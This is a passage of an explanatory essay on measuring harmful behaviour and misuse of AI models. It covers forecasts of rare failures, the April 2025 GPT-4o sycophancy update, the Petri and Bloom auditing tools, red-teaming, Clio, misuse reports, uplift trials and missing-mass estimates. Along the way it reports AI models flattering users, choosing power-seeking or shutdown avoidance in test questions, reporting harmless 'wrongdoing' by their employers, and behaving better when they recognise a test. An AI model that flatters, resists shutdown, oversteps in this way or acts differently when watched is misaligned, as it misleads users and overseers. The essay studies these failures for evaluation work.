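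The researchers also tested behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions such as "you are a health assistant", and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in cases where no prompt in the small test had raised this probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice between two options may not match what it would do in an open conversation.

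Classifier errors become a problem again when the method is applied to free text. Jones and colleagues mostly looked for specific texts or keywords, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. If an evaluator instead used a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a query's true elicitation probability of one in 10,000 would appear to be about one in 100, and the forecast would mainly reflect the classifier's mistakes.

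The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the queries in deployment, so it doesn't account for users who bring new kinds of problems to a chatbot. The deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while Jones and colleagues note that deployed models answer billions of queries a day.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned in 2025 that a harmful change can pass both automatic tests and trials with real users. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking human approval through flattering or agreeable answers that aren't better. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to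 act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests had given good results. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, which suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so it had no sycophancy score to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

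Part of the cause was a reward that OpenAI had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The user trial tested the model at the human interaction layer, but it measured approval, which a model can win through flattery. A user who is told that her weak business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up that evening and lose her savings a year later, and the trial would record a success but not the loss. Because the training had also rewarded approval, a high approval rate could show that the training had worked, but not that the model was good for its users.

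After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, let some users try new versions early, and take testers' impressions more seriously. Problems with a model's behaviour or personality can now block a release, as other safety risks can. Willison, who had found the company's first explanation thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

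A test for sycophancy would probably catch a repeat of this failure, but not a new behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. Testers' vague unease may be the only early sign of such a behaviour. OpenAI's account describes the model's behaviour but doesn't estimate how many people acted on the model's advice or what happened to them.

### Using models to audit long conversations

Sycophancy may take many turns to appear, and people can't hold thousands of long test conversations before every release. In 2025, Anthropic published two free tools that use models to run such tests. In Petri, a person writes a short instruction, such as to test whether the model will encourage a user's delusion. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the setting and simulates any software the tested model tries to use. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another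 approach. A judge model scores the finished transcript on a list of behaviours, such as deception and flattery.

Petri is suited to exploring many behaviours, while Bloom, the later tool, measures one chosen behaviour in detail. Bloom first uses a model to work out what the behaviour would look like, then generates scenarios, runs the conversations and scores them from 1 to 10. Its main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

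To check the scores, Anthropic's researchers rated 40 transcripts by hand. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, the best of 11 judges, and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 40 transcripts, the confidence interval for Opus 4.1 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. A high rank correlation also doesn't show that the cut-off of 7 is in the right place. A judge that scored every transcript two points higher than people did would have a perfect rank correlation but would put too many transcripts above the cut-off.

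Bloom's results don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the auditor is trying to produce it. If 20 of 100 audited conversations end with the model flattering a delusion, the rate among real users could be one in 50 or one in a million. The audit is more useful for comparing two versions of a model under the same pressure. Even then, the auditor adapts to each reply, so the two versions may face different conversations.

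The auditor and the judge may also share blind spots with the tested model, especially if one company built all three. In Petri's early trials, some models tried to report wrongdoing by their employers even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea. A judge that checked only whether the model reported wrongdoing could have scored this as good conduct. Reading the transcripts showed that the models had responded to the form of the story, regardless of whether anyone was in danger.

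### When a model recognises a test

An invented conversation may contain clues that it is a test, such as a company with an implausible name or a secret file that turns up conveniently. If the model behaves better when it notices them, the test will understate the harm. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but gives harmful replies 1% of the time otherwise. The measured rate will be 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make this estimate more precise but will not correct the bias.

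In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that the model can tell them apart when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result.

Anthropic found some evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests and that this can improve its behaviour. The model said it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from automated audits. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model behaved worse in some tests. Later models may recognise tests more often, or do so without mentioning it.

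Recognizing a test can also raise the measured rate of harm, because a model that takes a scene for fiction may play along and do something it wouldn't do to a real user. Deleting the transcripts in which a model mentions a test doesn't reliably correct the rate. It leaves in the cases where the model recognized the test without saying so, and it removes the least realistic scenarios, which may differ from the others in how strongly they encourage harmful behavior.

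Evaluators can reduce the clues that a model is being tested by starting from real conversations, with users' permission and without their personal details, and having the new model write the next reply. This shows how the model would respond to a real request, but not how the user would have answered. To find that out, the developer has to release the model to a small group first and compare their outcomes with those of similar people who still have the old version.

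## Measuring misuse nobody has listed in advance

Creative misuse is by definition missing from the evaluator's list of things to test for, so whether a use is creative depends on what the list contains. The fake research institute with its invented botanists counts only until somebody adds "invented scientists" to the list. The evaluator can then write test prompts for it and estimate a failure rate, as with harmful medical advice.

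A fixed test set can't measure creative misuse, however many prompts it has. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the requests in a set that covers 40 kinds of misuse, but helps with every kind outside the set. It scores 99% no matter how common those 40 kinds are in practice. If they make up 95% of what misusers attempt, the model refuses about 94% of attempts, but if they make up only half, it refuses about 50%.

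### Searching before release

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt by people or models to make a system produce harmful output. In its open-ended form, a developer gives specialists an unreleased model and a broad subject, such as fraud, instead of a list of prompts. The specialists try out ideas, follow up the promising ones and describe what they find. Some of their findings become new test categories. The findings don't show how common misuse is, because the testers look where they expect trouble. A team of ten fraud investigators may also think only of frauds they have investigated, and miss one that depends on knowing how universities hire.

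Models can search for longer than people can. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist starts with an archive of trivial tasks. In each round, it reads a random sample of the archive and writes a program that defines a new family of tasks, including instructions and a scoring rule. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty to the subject. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each remaining task several times. Consistent success counts as a discovered capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

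With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at about 10 cents per task. For example, GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple changes to a sentence. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human judgement (F1 of 0.86), but they were slightly too generous and less reliable on the hardest tasks. This is a drawback when searching for dangerous abilities, which are likely to involve hard tasks.

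The search was also far from complete. Even at the end, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were new. Repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks, but this may reflect only what one model tends to propose. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it found 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, including unusual combinations of disciplines that GPT-4o had not proposed. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models, although these could still miss some of the same tasks.

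The method finds capabilities, but somebody still has to recognise how people could misuse them. For example, if the subject wrote two hundred consistent biographies of invented scientists, the archive would record only a success at creative writing. The experiments also covered only tasks with a single text reply, so they couldn't reveal misuse that develops over a long conversation. Lu and colleagues recommend the method as an addition to existing safety tests, not a replacement.

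### Grouping real conversations

After release, users will try things that no tester thought of. Their conversations would show these uses, but there are too many for people to read, and many are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them.

Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation without private details, for instance by stating what the user asked for. A program converts each summary into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters. A model gives every cluster a title and description, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Analysts don't need to specify categories in advance. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94%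 to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can reveal misuse that is invisible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but investigators found that the accounts belonged to a coordinated network, and Anthropic banned them. Two hundred requests for biographies of invented scientists might also form a suspicious cluster.

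Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected risks before the 2024 US elections and after releasing a model that could operate a computer. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already prohibited, and the coordinated spam broke an existing rule too. These cases show that Clio can find unexpected patterns of behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it can find a kind of harm nobody has thought to prohibit.

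Clio can also expose gaps in other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, and compared the average rating of each cluster with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The correlation was 0.71, and where the two differed, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. This comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal harm that both the model and the classifiers miss.

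Clio is unsuited to detecting rare misuse. Suppose one user in a million asks for help with something catastrophic and presents the request as chemistry homework. Clio will probably put the conversation in a large cluster of genuine homework, and the cluster's title won't mention the misuse. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio also can't determine what users intend or what they do after the conversation.

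Clio's privacy protections make small groups harder to find. In ordinary use, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description contains private information. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off both protections and can link the results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see the results. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that Clio's output can reveal private information even with its ordinary protections on.

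### Misuse that somebody caught

Evaluators can also learn from reported misuse. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases from news reports, blogs and social media between January 2023 and March 2024. Two researchers read each report and revised their categories as new patterns appeared. In about nine out of ten cases, people had exploited a system's normal abilities rather than attacking the system. Most cases required little technical skill, and impersonating a real person was the most common tactic.

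Some of the cases broke no rules. In February 2024, for example, two activist groups generated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress to act on gun violence. Marchal and colleagues point out that such uses raise serious ethical concerns even when a company's policies allow them. A test set based only on those policies would leave these uses out.

The study reports that 27% of cases aimed to influence public opinion, 21% to make money and 18% to commit fraud. These may not be shares of cases, because the figures match a table that counts 249 uses of tactics, and one case can involve several tactics. The study also covers images, audio and video. The researchers linked a tactic to a medium 258 times, and the medium was text in only 78 of those, so the results are a poor guide to how people misuse language models.

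News reports also favour dramatic cases. A fake video of a president makes headlines, while a landlord who uses a chatbot to write threatening letters probably doesn't. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert operations and less noticeable harms may be missing from their data.

AI companies can detect misuse that never reaches the news. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that its investigators find cases through detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. Such figures depend on both the amount of misuse and the share the company detects. Suppose a company catches 10% of 1,000 harmful operations one year and 20% of 800 the next. Its count rises from 100 to 160, although misuse has fallen by a fifth.

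Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work instead of just answering questions. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical, so they show that such misuse occurs but not how common it is.

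Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is much larger, but it still leaves out everyone who escaped detection. If skilled misusers escape more often, the sample will make misusers in general look less skilled than they are.

Reports from different companies can also give different impressions. In October 2025, OpenAI described people adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware. Both accounts may be accurate, because each company sees different activity. Google's group also learns about attacks from outside its own AI services. Its May 2026 report, for example, drew on Mandiant's investigations of security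 breaches as well as on activity involving Google's Gemini models.

Even a perfect detector at one company would miss some misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that harmful operations seldom stay on one platform and may use several companies' models. The founders of the sham institute could get biographies from one company's model and staff portraits from another's, so neither company would see the whole scheme.

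### Trials that measure what people achieve

An uplift trial compares what people achieve with a model and without it. Nobody has to label the model's replies as dangerous, because the researchers measure the outcome directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. It tested whether language models help people with almost no laboratory experience perform tasks that mimic the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

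The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used a model. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

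This comparison is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. They calculate that, with the low rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

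Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and more people in the group with models reached 21 of them than in the other group. Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes the possibility of no benefit, and the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded.

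The null result therefore suggests only that the models didn't give novices a very large advantage under these conditions, not that they were useless. It is much weaker evidence about newer models. In the participants' conversations, the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, an obstacle that a more accurate model might remove. Other obstacles may last longer. For example, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily from a demonstration than from text. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared yet.

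The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. Since the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, the trial didn't test whether a novice could obtain them or set up a laboratory alone.

Persuasion is easier to test with newer models because an experiment takes minutes instead of weeks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured it through real donations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A control group had a conversation unrelated to the charity.

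Compared with the control group, people who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The model's effect was about three times as large, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The study compares a model with professionals rather than people with and without a model, so it isn't strictly an uplift trial. It is still relevant to misuse because someone running a fraud could use a model in place of human persuaders.

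Asking the targets whether they had been deceived would have been a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In earlier experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the claims that people and models made, and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims and whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

The result also depends on when researchers measure it. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In the attitude experiments, the model's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points after five to ten months. This fading would matter to a political campaign that needs votes months later, but not to a fraudster who needs only one payment. The donation experiment also involved a well-known charity, small sums and paid volunteers,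 so it can't show how many people would send their savings to a stranger.

Neither study required labels for individual replies, but researchers still had to choose the outcome in advance. An experiment on donations would not reveal the sham institute. Trials are therefore more useful for measuring how serious a kind of misuse is after red-teaming or monitoring has found it.

### Estimating what remains unseen

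None of these methods directly shows how much misuse is still undiscovered. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch animals and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calls the total probability of all unseen kinds the "missing mass". The usual way to estimate it comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and Good published it in 1953:

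missing mass ≈ N₁/N

The chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is about N₁/N, where N is the number of findings so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If red-teamers have made 200 findings, and 30 of them are each the only example of their kind, the chance is about 30/200, or 15%.

An evaluator can see why this works by setting aside one finding and checking whether its kind appears among the other 199. The kind will be missing only if it appeared once in the full set. If the evaluator repeats this check for every finding, 30 of the 200 will be of a kind not found among the rest.

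The estimate can be far off when the sample is small. *Why language models hallucinate*, which uses the method to study facts that appear only once in training data, gives a limit on the error. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 200 findings and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this limit is 36 percentage points, so the formula guarantees only that the true chance is below about 51%. With 20,000 findings, the limit would be 3.6 points. The actual error will usually be smaller, because the guarantee covers even the worst case. If 20 other kinds had appeared exactly twice, a common approximation would give a margin of about ±8 points for the 200 findings.

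The estimate also depends on how the evaluator sorts findings into kinds. If every fake organisation counts as a different kind, many kinds will be found only once and the estimate will be high, but it may be close to zero if they all count as "fraud". The evaluator has to fix the categories before calculating the estimate. Even then, it doesn't show how many kinds remain undiscovered or how harmful they are. An estimate of 15% could come from one common kind of misuse that the testers missed, or from a thousand rare ones.

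The more serious problem is that the method assumes that findings are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. Red-teamers violate this assumption when they read one another's reports and try something else. So does automated capability discovery, because the scientist model is given earlier tasks and told to propose new ones. The rate at which its proposals were still new, 20%, therefore describes that search procedure, not what users will do.

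Misusers also adapt. Suppose the estimate of 15% is correct, so that 85 of the next 100 attempts at misuse would be of known kinds, and the developer then blocks those kinds. If the people behind 40 of those 85 attempts switch to something that isn't on the list, 55 of the 100 attempts will be new. Anthropic reports that sophisticated misusers do continually test its safeguards and try to get around them. A larger sample from before the block wouldn't correct the estimate, because the block changes what people try.

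No published study seems to apply the Good–Turing estimate to red-teaming. The estimate could still help a developer decide when one team has done enough. If the same people test the same model in the same way, and the share of findings that appear only once falls from 15% to 2%, further testing by that team will probably reveal little that is new. A team with different expertise might still quickly find new kinds of misuse.
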